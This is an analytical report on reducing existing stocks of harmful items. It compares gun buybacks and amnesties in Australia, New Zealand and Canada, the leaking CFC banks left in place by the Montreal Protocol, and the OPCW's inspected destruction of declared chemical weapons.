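Surveys suggest that Australians owned about 3.2 million guns before the buyback and 2.5 million after it, a fall of about a fifth. By 2024 they legally owned more than 4 million, according to *Guns in Australia* (2025), a fact sheet from the Australia Institute, a think tank that favours stricter gun laws. This is a net gain of about 55,000 a year, close to Australia's average annual imports in the decade to 1997. *The big melt* similarly reports that Australians destroyed a million guns and then imported a million different ones.

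Most of the new guns are types that the ban left legal, such as bolt-action rifles, which fire more slowly than semi-automatics. The stock of banned guns has therefore not recovered in the same way. Australia's population has also grown by almost half, so there are now about 15 guns per 100 people, down from about 17 in 1996.

It is unclear how soon owners replaced their guns. Some dealers reported booming sales during the buyback, but the secretary of a Victorian dealers' association said owners were replacing only eight of every hundred guns they handed in. Most of the recovery in gun numbers probably came later, through ordinary sales.

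Fewer Australians own guns than before, but those who do own more of them. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill 2010) cites surveys in which the share of households with a gun fell from 15 percent in 1992 to 8 percent in 2000. The government's survey found 14 percent in mid-1997, so either much of the drop came after the buyback or the surveys are not comparable. In New South Wales, 75 people now own more than 100 guns each. Vision of Humanity's *Gun ownership and peacefulness* warns that such concentration makes a single theft or violent owner more dangerous.

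Australia held a second national buyback, for handguns, in 2003 after a student shot and killed two people at Monash University in Melbourne. It collected 68,727 handguns. When senators asked about its cost during the 2007–08 budget hearings, the Attorney-General's Department was still assessing the states' administrative expenses.

### Whether the buyback saved lives

Researchers have evaluated the 1996 reforms many times and still disagree about their effects. They can't easily separate the effect of the buyback from that of the licensing, storage and registration rules that came with it. Every state also adopted the rules at about the same time, so no part of the country was left unaffected for comparison.

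Reuter and Mouzos compared national trends on seven measures before and after the reforms, using less than five years of post-reform data. Chapman and colleagues, in 2006 and again in 2016, tested whether deaths fell faster after 1996 than before. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, used structural-break tests, which search a series for points where its pattern changes. Leigh and Neill compared the states, because if the buyback saved lives, gun deaths should have fallen most where people gave up the most guns. Owners had surrendered 6,400 guns per 100,000 people in Tasmania but only 1,800 in the Australian Capital Territory.

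These methods have the most data on suicide. Guns were involved in 435 suicides and 64 homicides in Australia in 1993. If deaths occur independently, chance typically changes a yearly count by about its square root, which is 21 suicides (5 percent) or 8 homicides (more than 12 percent). A 10 percent effect on homicides would therefore take years to detect.

Leigh and Neill found that Australia's buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent, with no significant change in deaths by other means. Lee and Suardi found little evidence of any effect. In 2006, Chapman and colleagues found that gun suicides and gun homicides were falling at least twice as fast as before the reforms. With ten more years of data, they found that total gun deaths had fallen by about 3 percent a year before the reforms and 5 percent a year after them. But the trend in suicides and homicides without guns had improved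 even more, so they could not say whether the laws were responsible. Something else, such as better treatment of depression, might have reduced deaths both with and without guns.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the reforms. Gun suicides had already been falling for a decade before Port Arthur. If the reforms sped up the decline from 3 to 5 percent a year, the rate after ten years would be 60 percent of its original level instead of 74 percent. That would be a large benefit, but it would build up gradually, and structural-break tests are poor at detecting gradual change in a short series.

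Leigh and Neill's estimate, on the other hand, looks too large for the buyback alone to explain. It would mean removing a fifth of the guns prevented four-fifths of gun suicides. This is possible if the buyback disarmed many households completely, but the new licensing and storage rules may also have changed most in the states that surrendered the most guns. Tasmania, for example, had both lax laws and the highest surrender rate. With only eight states and territories, several of them small, a few unusual years could also affect the result.

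The researchers also disagree about whether people switched to other methods. Alpers and Ghazarian write that no study has found this, but Reuter and Mouzos say their results are consistent with switching, because total suicides did not fall in the first years and hangings made up a growing share.

The evidence on homicide is consistent with either a useful effect or none. The banned guns were seldom used in murders. Nearly half of those surrendered in Victoria were low-powered .22 rifles, and almost all the rest were shotguns. Reuter and Mouzos calculate that eliminating half of all homicides with rifles and shotguns would have reduced total homicides by only 5 percent. Their data were compatible with a fall of 10 percent. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* estimates about as large an effect on gun homicides as on suicides, but less precisely. In 2006, Baker and McPhedran, who worked for pro-gun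 groups, found no effect on gun homicides. The share of homicides committed with guns also fell in New Zealand, which still allowed semi-automatics at the time.

The case is strongest for mass shootings, which the ban was meant to prevent. Alpers and Ghazarian count 14 of them, with 117 deaths, in the 15 years before the reforms, and no public mass shootings in the 20 years after. Reuter and Mouzos had only five years of data, and in a comment on their paper the economist Anne Piehl concluded that the absence of mass shootings in that period could easily be due to chance. Four of the six years before the reforms had seen a mass shooting, a yearly probability of 0.67. Piehl mistakenly put the chance of five years without one at 13.5 percent, which is 0.67^5, the chance of a mass shooting in every one of the five years. The chance of none is 0.33^5, or about 0.4 percent.

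Even 0.4 percent probably overstates the evidence. Governments act after an unusually bad run, so some improvement was likely without any reform, and mass shootings may inspire imitators, which would make them cluster. New Zealand also went more than 20 years without a large mass shooting before 2019, with semi-automatics still legal. Family killings did not stop in Australia either, and a farmer in Western Australia shot six relatives dead in 2018. Still, the ban probably made public massacres rarer or less deadly, because the types of rifle used at Port Arthur became much harder to get.

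Later summaries of the Australian evidence still disagree. The Harvard Chan School's *Bulletins*, a digest of firearms research, concludes that both homicide and suicide fell. Duenow and Connelly (2023), in *The effect of gun buy‐back law reform on homicides and suicides*, call the effect on gun deaths in general "still largely unresolved". The Australian results are also a poor guide to voluntary buybacks in American cities, which pay small sums for any gun and leave owners free to buy another. Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021), in *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, found no evidence that these American programs reduce gun crime.

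### Amnesties: who hands in what

In the years after the buyback, several states held amnesties for owners who had missed it, usually without compensation. A four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001 brought in 5,772 guns, while owners registered another 72,000 and kept them. More than nine in ten of the guns affected stayed in private hands, but the police now knew where they were. The American machine-gun amnesty of 1968 had also let owners keep the guns they registered.

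The first national amnesty since the reforms ran from July to September 2017. People handed in more than 57,000 guns, according to WRVO's *Australia Says Gun Amnesty Netted 57,000 Illegal Weapons*, including 24,831 in New South Wales, 16,375 in Queensland and 9,175 in Victoria. The total would be 22 percent of the 260,000 illegal guns that officials had estimated were in circulation, but they admitted that the true number could be much higher.

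Fewer than 2,500 of the 57,000 guns, or about 4 percent, were semi-automatic or fully automatic weapons of the kinds targeted in 1996. People also handed in a rusting rocket launcher, a German machine gun from the First World War and a pistol from about 1860. Many of the guns had probably sat in sheds and attics until someone inherited a house or tidied up.

Few of the surrendered guns are likely to have come from criminals. Nobody can count them, because people must be able to hand in guns without being questioned, but prices suggest that criminals have little reason to take part. Police in New South Wales found that most guns they tracked on the illegal market sold for at least four times the shop price. A criminal who surrendered one would get nothing for it and would have to pay that price to replace it. Stopping the supply to criminals takes other methods. A specialist police unit in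 the state seized only 216 guns in its first 18 months, far fewer than the 2001 amnesty collected in four months, but it took them from suspected traffickers. Thieves steal about 2,000 guns a year from legal owners.

Amnesties still reduce the number of guns that thieves could find, and people continue to hand in unwanted ones. *Gun Control in Tasmania* (Blake 2005) reports that Tasmanians surrendered more than 5,600 guns in the three years after 2001, about a sixth of the number the state collected in the buyback. Police destroyed about 5,000 of them and kept 100 for their forensic library.

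Since July 2021 Australia has had a permanent amnesty, under which people can take an unregistered gun to a police station or a participating dealer at any time. This suits someone who finds a gun while clearing out a relative's house, but with no deadline, it puts little pressure on people who are deliberately keeping unregistered guns.

### New Zealand: a buyback without a count

New Zealand attended the Australian ministers' meeting in 1996 but did not adopt the ban. In March 2019 a gunman used semi-automatic rifles to kill 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatics within a month, and the police ran a compulsory buyback from July to December.

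The police had no list of the affected guns, because New Zealand had stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1983. COLFO's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, a statement from a gun owners' council, reports that 61,332 guns were handed in, out of an estimated stock of 55,000 to 240,000. These figures put compliance between 26 and 112 percent. Compliance cannot exceed 100 percent, so the lowest estimate of the stock must have been too low, unless people also handed in guns that it did not cover. Australia's range is narrower, at 40 to 80 percent.

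Import records might have narrowed the range. In *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, the New Zealand National Party, then in opposition, complained that Customs and the police recorded lawful imports differently and that the police had not reconciled the two sets of records. The party's count of 57,716 guns may come from an earlier tally. Matching the records would at least have put an upper limit on the number of banned guns that could have entered the country legally, though it would not have shown how many had since broken or left.

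*Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, found that the scheme's effectiveness could not be judged without better information on the stock of guns, the NZ Herald reported. Forecasts put compensation at about NZ$120 million, or nearly NZ$2,000 a gun. Administration was expected to cost NZ$18 million but had reached NZ$35 million. In 2023 New Zealand opened a new register and gave licence holders five years to enter their guns, so officials would have a better count before any future ban.

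### Canada: years between the ban and the offer

Canada took much longer to collect banned guns. In April 2020 a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, and on 1 May the federal government banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. Owners could no longer use or sell them, but an amnesty let them keep the guns locked up until a buyback was ready. The government extended the amnesty several times and added hundreds more models in 2024 and 2025.

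Canada also lacked aLOT of the records needed to count its banned guns, because Parliament abolished the register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and officials destroyed most of its records. AR-15s stayed on a separate register because the law already restricted them, but many of the other banned models were not on it. Early estimates of the number of banned guns ranged from about 150,000, according to the government, to more than 500,000, according to the industry.

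The Canadian government began with businesses, which had inventories and licences to protect, and collected about 12,000 guns from them by spring 2025. It then tested the scheme for private owners in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, where it expected about 200 guns and received 25. The national scheme for individuals opened in January 2026, with about C$250 million to pay for some 136,000 guns. The 12,000 guns from businesses equal about 9 percent of that number, or 2 percent of the industry's estimate, though neither total was meant to measure dealers' stock.

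Private owners probably held back because Alberta and Saskatchewan opposed the scheme, the Conservative opposition promised to scrap it, and each extension of the amnesty gave them reason to think that waiting was safe. Australia's buyback had the support of every state and a firm deadline, and it closed 17 months after the massacre. Canada grandfathered handguns instead of buying them back. Since October 2022, most owners have been able to keep theirs but not sell them to another individual.

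### Australia after Bondi

On 14 December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The older of the two suspects, whom police shot dead, had a licence and six registered guns, so the types of gun banned in 1996 were no longer the main issue. New South Wales limited hunters to four guns each and most other licence holders to ten, according to The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute.

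Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national buyback, but it stalled over who would pay and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). The federal government paid for the whole 1996 buyback through a dedicated tax, but this time it asked the states to share the cost. New South Wales was the only state to sign up by late October, The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported, and the Australian Capital Territory has since joined. The others have set up their own schemes or, like Queensland, ruled out a buyback.

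New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November 2026 at six police stations. Crosby (2026) pointed out in *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* that the government had not finished the rules on who could keep extra guns, and that owners in Armidale, Tamworth, Moree and Inverell could not hand in guns until January. For now the state pays up to A$1,000 a gun. A second phase, due in early 2027, will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns.

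Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Up to 274,000 guns, almost a quarter of the state's total, may be over the limits. The 1,949 guns surrendered are 0.7 percent of that number, or 4 percent with the applications included. In 1996–97 the state collected about 13,000 guns a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because many owners can't yet know whether they will qualify for an exemption, and owners of expensive guns have good reason to wait for the second phase.

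So far, the limits seem to have had a larger effect by reducing sales than the buyback has had by collecting guns. Dealers' sales in New South Wales fell from about 5,000 guns a month in 2025 to about 2,000 in 2026, according to The Point. That drop of about 3,000 a month is larger than the number of guns the buyback collected in November, although some of the lost sales would only have moved existing guns between owners. The number of guns in the state had begun to fall before the buyback opened, for the first time since 2003.

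New South Wales did not register rifles and shotguns in 1996, but it does now. Once the exemption rules are final, officials should be able to count the registered guns that exceed the limits and, when the buyback closes, how many of those their owners still hold. The state could then measure the compliance rate for registered guns, though not for guns that were never registered.

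## CFCs left in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, took almost the opposite approach to Australia's buyback. It ended production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) but let owners keep the products that already contained them. CFCs are stable gases that do not burn or poison people, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. Their stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation.

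A rifle can rust away without harming anyone, but CFCs do their damage by leaking out of the equipment and foam that hold them. Relying on attrition therefore means accepting most of the harm the stock can do, spread over several decades.

### What the treaty controls

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits each country's production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can report zero consumption while millions of its refrigerators run on CFCs. Its definition of a controlled substance also "excludes any controlled substance or mixture which is in a manufactured product", so CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, is controlled in a storage cylinder but not inside a refrigerator. The Protocol also exempts reuse, since the "amount recycled and reused is not to be considered as 'production'".

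Developed countries had to cut CFC production and consumption to a quarter of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. They could keep producing some CFCs for developing countries, which had until 2010 to phase them out.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995) explained that the American programme likewise did not control use, so industry and the public could keep using CFCs made or imported before the phase-out. Companies could also import used CFCs after 1996.

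The treaty also lets countries subtract destroyed CFCs from their production figures, which weakens the case for destroying old stock. A country that destroys 100 tonnes can make 100 new tonnes and still report zero production. EPA at first proposed to let anyone who destroyed old CFCs make or import new CFCs equal to 85 percent of the amount destroyed. Industry and environmental groups objected that this would undermine the phase-out, and EPA restricted the allowance to applicants with an essential use.

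### A chiller after the phase-out

A chiller cools the water for a large building's air conditioning. One that holds 500 kilograms of CFC and leaks 15 percent a year needs 75 kilograms added annually. After 1996 that gas had to come from stockpiles or other machines. *Introduction to Life-Cycle Refrigerant Management* (2024), a briefing note from the treaty's secretariat, distinguishes three steps. Recovery means collecting the gas from a machine, recycling means basic cleaning before reuse, and reclamation means reprocessing it to a set standard of purity, often at a central plant.

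One scrapped chiller, if the technician recovers all its gas, can keep six others topped up for a year. But the total supply keeps shrinking. If there are no stockpiles and each machine leaks a fraction l of its charge a year, the fraction r that owners must scrap each year to keep the rest full is

r = l / (1 + l)

At a leak rate of 15 percent, owners have to scrap 13 percent of the chillers each year to keep the rest filled, which halves the number of chillers in about five years. At 5 percent, they have to scrap only 4.8 percent a year, and halving takes about 14 years. The calculation is idealised, because stockpiles and smuggled gas relieve the shortage and technicians never recover all the refrigerant. It still shows why ending production can retire machines that nobody has banned. Owners of registered machine guns faced no such pressure, because guns don't need refilling with a substance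 that is no longer made.

Congress also taxed new CFCs, at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995, but did not tax gas recovered within the country. For the chiller in the example, the 1995 rate came to about $900 a year, little compared with the price of a new machine. The tax alone probably persuaded few owners to replace a chiller, but it gave them a reason to fix leaks.

Since July 1992, American law has barred technicians from knowingly venting CFCs when they service or scrap equipment. Under rules that EPA issued in 1993, the owner of a large air-conditioning system that leaked more than 15 percent a year had to repair it, normally within 30 days, or commit to converting or retiring it. EPA later lowered the threshold to 10 percent. Leaks also raise electricity bills. In an example from the secretariat's note, losing 10 percent of the refrigerant cuts a system's efficiency by 15 percent.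 An owner who faced a repair order, an uncertain refrigerant supply and a high electricity bill had good reason to buy a new chiller before the old one wore out.

*Recovery and Destruction of ODS Banks* (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2009) cites expert forecasts that servicing old CFC equipment worldwide would take up to 30,000 tonnes of gas a year once production ended in 2010, but only 3,000 tonnes by 2015, an average fall of 37 percent a year. The agency, a campaign group, thought the tonnages might be too high. The forecasts also measure demand for gas, not the number of machines.

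### Banks and release fractions

Atmospheric scientists call the CFC still held in equipment, foam and stores a bank. The share of it that escapes each year is the release fraction. Once production has stopped,

yearly emission = release fraction × bank

While factories are still running, one must add the gas that escapes during manufacture and first use.

The release fraction depends on the product. For a bank of 1,000 tonnes, the table uses starting values from the supplement to *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, 2022). For refrigeration, the supplement gives a lifetime in years, which the table converts to a yearly rate.

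| Use | Yearly release | Half-life | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration with serviceable joints, such as chillers | 9.5% | 7 years | 368 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Sealed refrigeration, such as household refrigerators | 4.9% | 14 years | 607 tonnes | 223 tonnes |
| Closed-cell insulating foam | 3.66% | 19 years | 689 tonnes | 327 tonnes |

In the first year the chillers release 95 tonnes and the foam 37, but the amount left in the chillers shrinks so fast that after about 15 years the foam releases more. Collection of old CFCs therefore has to begin early for chillers. Foam leaves more time but is much harder to collect. Spray cans leave too little time for collection, since their contents escape within about two years.

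### How much is left, and what it costs the ozone layer

Nobody has a register of old refrigerators, so researchers have estimated the banks in two ways. The first is to add up all past production and subtract all past emissions, which they infer from CFC concentrations in the air and the gas's atmospheric lifetime. The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, show that if true production was 5 percent higher than reported, the estimated 2011 bank of CFC-11, the main foam gas, grows by about half. An assumed lifetime of 45 years implies that the bank was empty by 2010, while one averaging 63 years implies that it still held almost a million tonnes. The second method is to tally sales of each product and apply leak rates.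 It relies on industry reports and uses measurements of the air only as a rough check.

Lickley and her colleagues set plausible ranges for production, leakage during manufacture and release fractions, and simulated a million possible histories of the banks. They then gave more weight to histories whose emissions matched those inferred from atmospheric measurements. The best matches implied that factories had made about 13 percent more CFC-11 than earlier assessments assumed. They also implied that a substantial bank of CFC-12 remained, although the 2018 international assessment had considered it exhausted. The team projected that about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 would escape between 2020 and 2100.

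The researchers then asked when chlorine over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level, a common benchmark for recovery of the ozone hole. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the researchers converted emissions into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

| Banks destroyed | Antarctic chlorine back at 1980 level | CFC emissions, 2000–2100 (CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2080 | 34 billion tonnes |
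| In 2020 | 2074 | 25 billion tonnes |
| In 2000 | 2067 | none |

The banks that remained in 2020 thus account for a delay of six years and about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For comparison, the European Union's climate pledge at the time implied a cut of about 7 billion tonnes by 2030. Both figures for the banks are upper limits on what a recovery programme could achieve, because nobody could collect every refrigerator and foam panel.

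The table also shows that by 2020, 86 percent of the century's projected CFC-12 emissions had already occurred and could no longer be prevented, compared with only 48 percent of CFC-11 emissions. The simple formula gives nearly the same split over 20 years, with chillers losing 86 percent of their CFCs and foam losing 53 percent.

Two later studies by the same group revised some of these findings. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) estimated atmospheric lifetimes together with the banks, instead of assuming the lifetimes. They found shorter lifetimes of 49 years for CFC-11 and 85 years for CFC-12. If the gas disappears from the air faster, past emissions must have been higher to produce the measured concentrations, which leaves less in the banks.

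Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022) returned to the longer, assumed lifetimes and covered more chemicals. They again found larger banks than the official assessments had. Most of the CFC-11 was in foam, and most of the CFC-12 was in refrigeration equipment with serviceable joints, where it is easier to recover. Changing the assumption about when owners scrap equipment raised their estimate of the 2020 CFC-11 bank by about 25 percent. The finding that large banks exist looks secure, but the delay could easily be a few years longer or shorter than six.

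### Smuggling in the 1990s

The phase-out created a price gap that smugglers exploited. Rich countries had stopped making CFCs for themselves but still had millions of machines that needed them, while factories in developing countries could produce them until 2010. Used gas was legal to import into the United States, and new gas looks like well-cleaned used gas. EPA reported that smugglers mislabelled shipments and filed fraudulent documents. In 1994 the agency set up a task force with the customs and tax authorities, and an industry coalition formed its own committee to help.

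Tax authorities had an interest in the smuggling because, at the 1995 rate, a 20-tonne container of CFC-12 avoided about $236,000 in tax. Any exemption for old items needs a way to prove their age, which is difficult for a gas because it has no serial number. The exemption for old ammunition magazines in the American ban of 1994 had created a similar problem.

### The unexpected CFC-11 of the 2010s

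In May 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency said it had evidence of widespread illegal production in China, and in August the Chinese authorities announced a crackdown, according to headlines listed under Cooling Post's *Call to recover and destroy existing CFC bank*. A year later another team traced an increase in annual emissions of about 7,000 tonnes to eastern China. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019.

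The violation was probably larger than the rise in emissions. Old foam and equipment were leaking less each year as the bank ran down, so total emissions should have been falling. Lickley and colleagues' 2021 study estimated that the bank released 54,400 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, while total emissions were 77,600. The difference, 23,200 tonnes a year, came from something else, most likely new production. The uncertainty range is about 14,000 to 36,000 tonnes. At the bottom of that range, eastern China could have been the only source, but the researchers think this unlikely. They also found about 18,000 tonnes a year of unexplained CFC-12 emissions, though the uncertainty range for that estimate just includes zero.

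Legal banks made illegal production harder to detect, because a molecule from a new factory is identical to one from an old refrigerator. Scientists can detect cheating only if they know how much the old equipment should be leaking. In a 2020 study, Lickley and colleagues found that emissions up to 2012 could have come from the banks alone. New production also adds to future emissions, because most CFC-11 used in foam stays there at first. The researchers estimated that the unreported production could have added about 140,000 tonnes to the bank.

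Still, the treaty has a check that gun laws lack, because a few dozen monitoring stations can measure what the whole world is leaking.

### Attempts to recover and destroy the banks

The parties to the treaty have discussed the banks for decades without requiring anyone to empty them. In 2008 they agreed to fund pilot projects on collection and destruction. The next year Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment that would have made developed countries recover and destroy a set share of their banks in some sectors. It would also have let the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty, pay for a worldwide programme. The parties did not adopt the amendment.

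Voluntary recovery had achieved little by then. The Fund had paid for at least 100 recovery and recycling projects, yet 11 developing countries that answered a survey had recovered only 23 of the 4,275 tonnes in easily accessible refrigeration equipment, or about half a percent. The Environmental Investigation Agency used this figure to argue for more money. But recovering gas takes time and special cylinders, while venting it is free and hard to detect. Reclaimed gas can cost more than new gas, and many countries have no destruction plant. Those that ship the gas abroad have to follow the rules for hazardous waste.

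The agency warned that generous payments for destroying CFCs, for example through carbon credits, could tempt factories to make CFCs just to have them destroyed. UN CASA has a similar worry about paying cash for guns. The risk is greater with CFCs because a chemical plant can produce them by the tonne.

Foam is even harder to deal with, because somebody has to separate it from demolished buildings and shredding it releases the gas. Lickley and colleagues mention careful burial in landfill, where soil can break down some of the CFC. Removing foam that still insulates a building could harm the climate if the building then needs more heating.

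In 2024 the parties received an expert report on managing refrigerants and held a workshop on it. The secretariat wrote in its note for the workshop that the treaty leaves the end-of-life treatment of these gases to individual countries. By October 2026 the Multilateral Fund was helping 127 developing countries to list their banks of used or unwanted gases and plan how to collect and dispose of them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

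At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties approved another destruction technology, which uses a steam plasma arc. They also agreed on US$695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, mainly to phase out the gases that replaced CFCs. Of this, $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat reported no agreement on measures against illegal trade or on new monitoring stations.

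### A mistake or the price of agreement?

*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, a 2020 commentary, calls the leaking banks a major gap in the treaty's strategy. But a ban on possession would have been hard to negotiate in 1987. A small number of companies made CFCs, while hundreds of millions of households and businesses owned products that contained them, often with no replacement gas that would work in the same machine. A treaty that required owners to scrap their refrigerators would have attracted far more opposition and fewer signatures. Letting them keep and service their equipment was probably a worthwhile concession to get the factories closed, which prevented much greater damage.

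That argument doesn't apply to equipment that owners were throwing away. Requiring them to have the gas recovered at disposal would not have deprived them of anything they wanted, and the United States had banned venting by 1992. If rich countries had paid to implement such a requirement worldwide and it had prevented just a quarter of the emissions from 2000 onwards, the climate benefit would have been almost as large as from destroying every CFC bank left in 2020. Leaving CFCs in working machines was a reasonable compromise, but governments should have required their recovery from scrapped ones.

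It is now too late to recover most CFC refrigerant. At the release rate for chillers, only about 7 percent of the gas in use in 2000 would remain in 2026. The new inventories will mostly list hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less harmful gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that HCFCs made up about 77 percent by mass of the banks they studied. Countries are due to stop producing HCFCs by 2030, and much of the HCFC in refrigeration is still recoverable.

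## Verified destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, requires members to destroy every chemical weapon they have, in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This is much stricter than the Montreal Protocol, which let owners keep their old refrigerators and never required anyone to empty them of refrigerant. The OPCW is based in The Hague and has 193 member states.

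On 7 July 2023 a plant in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, the last of the chemical weapons that OPCW members had declared by then. The OPCW (2023) announced that inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemicals by that day. No gun buyback has come close to 100 percent compliance, but the figure here covers only the weapons that governments had declared.

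### From declaration to closure

A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons. It must list every storage site, give the type and quantity of the weapons at each, and outline how it will destroy them. Category 1 covers weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents and sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. Category 2 covers weapons based on other toxic chemicals. Category 3 covers unfilled shells and bombs, and equipment made for chemical attacks.

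Inspectors then visit each site and compare the declaration with what is in the bunkers. They count the munitions and containers and attach seals and tags so they can tell on later visits whether anyone has moved anything. The weapons stay under these controls until they leave for a destruction plant.

Before a destruction plant opens, the state submits the plant's design and a yearly schedule, and agrees with the OPCW on what inspectors will check and how. The state chooses the method, but the result must be impossible to turn back into a weapon. The treaty also forbids dumping weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits, as armies used to do.

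Inspectors stay at the plant while it is destroying weapons. They match each batch to the inventory, follow it through the process in person or with cameras and instruments, and review the plant's records. The OPCW (2024) counted 2,572 inspector days at three American plants in 2023, the equivalent of seven inspectors on duty every day of the year. Those plants destroyed the country's last 358 tonnes. Inspectors also verified the destruction of what was left over, including liquid waste at a treatment plant in Texas and rocket motors at an army depot in Alabama.

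After a state destroys its last weapon, it certifies that it has finished, inspectors confirm that the storage sites are empty, and the destruction plant closes. States must also destroy the factories that made the weapons or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use. Fourteen states declared 97 such factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

Inspectors spent a total of 236,150 days at 46 destruction plants, according to *Destruction*, a summary by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government office that deals with the OPCW. That is a little over three inspector days for every tonne destroyed.

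### What eight countries destroyed

The OPCW publishes a total for each chemical and names seven of the eight countries. The eighth, widely understood to be South Korea, asked the OPCW not to name it. Its amount in the table is the total minus the other seven countries' amounts.

| Country | Tonnes declared | Destruction finished |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39,967 | September 2017 |
| United States | 27,770 | July 2023 |
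| Libya | about 1,400, mostly ingredients | late 2017 |
| Syria | about 1,300 | January 2016 |
| India | about 1,050 | March 2009 |
| Unnamed member | roughly 800 | 2008 |
| Albania | 17 | July 2007 |
| Iraq | not weighed (remnants in two bunkers) | 2018 |

Nerve agents, chiefly VX and sarin, made up about 60 percent of the total. Most of the rest was sulfur mustard and lewisite, which are both blister agents. The last line of the OPCW's list gives 72,304 tonnes declared and 71,304 destroyed. The lower figure is evidently a misprint, because the two categories above it add up to 72,304 in both columns. The total also includes 2.9 tonnes that members withdrew instead of destroying, for uses the treaty permits, such as research on protection against chemical weapons.

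The OPCW counts weapons left over from earlier wars separately. By the end of 2023, nineteen countries had declared 153,431 chemical munitions made before 1946 and had destroyed about 78 percent of them. Japan is responsible for the chemical munitions its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Of the 115,741 that China has declared, 88,155 have been destroyed. Japan works with China on the problem but counts 115,520, which is 221 fewer.

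Attrition works poorly for chemical weapons, as these old munitions show. Shells corrode and leak, but after 80 years in the ground many can still hurt people, and they are harder to find and more dangerous to handle.

### Why it took 26 years

The treaty gave members until April 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons, with interim deadlines of 1 percent of Category 1 weapons by 2000, 20 percent by 2002 and 45 percent by 2004. It allowed one extension of up to five years, to April 2012. No country that had declared weapons by then met the 2007 deadline. Albania, which had 17 tonnes, came closest, finishing in July 2007.

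In the United States, the main obstacle was disagreement over how to destroy the weapons. The army wanted to burn them, but people living near the depots feared the emissions. Congress had barred the army from moving the weapons to other states, so each of the nine sites needed its own plant. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei 2023) quotes a leader of the citizens' commission in Kentucky, who said the main challenge was persuading the military to neutralise the agents chemically instead of incinerating them.

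The residents of Kentucky and Colorado won that argument, but this long delayed the destruction. The United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock by early 2012. The last tenth took eleven more years because the Colorado plant did not start work until 2015 and the Kentucky plant until 2019. Other members had agreed in 2011 to let late countries continue destroying their stocks under closer reporting. Rozei writes that American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would call the delay hypocritical. The United States finished more than two months before its final deadline of 30 September 2023.

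Russia's main problem was money. It had inherited the world's largest stock from the Soviet Union, along with a collapsing economy, and it missed the 2000 deadline for destroying 1 percent of the stock. Its first plant opened in December 2002. Foreign governments helped pay for later plants. The United States contributed about $1 billion, mostly for one at Shchuchye, near the Urals. Once it had seven plants, Russia worked fast and finished almost six years before the United States.

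In the mid-1980s the American army expected to spend about $2 billion on destroying its chemical weapons. Later tallies came to roughly $40 billion, or $1.4 million a tonne. Verification cost far less. The OPCW spent about €30 million on verification and inspections in 2023, including visits to ordinary chemical factories. Under the treaty, countries pay to destroy the weapons they own, so poor countries have needed donors.

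### Whether the declarations were complete

Inspectors have to establish that a state declared all its chemical weapons and destroyed all those it declared. They can verify destruction largely by counting. If a state declares 10,000 shells and inspectors count 10,000 into the plant and none out, there is little doubt that the shells were destroyed. The serious accusations against member states have been about keeping weapons back rather than faking their destruction.

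Proving that a declaration is complete means showing that nothing was left out, and even small omissions matter. One percent of Russia's stock would be 400 tonnes, about 24 times Albania's entire stock. A state can also leave things out by mistake. The United States amended its declaration six times in 2023 alone, the year it finished destroying its stock.
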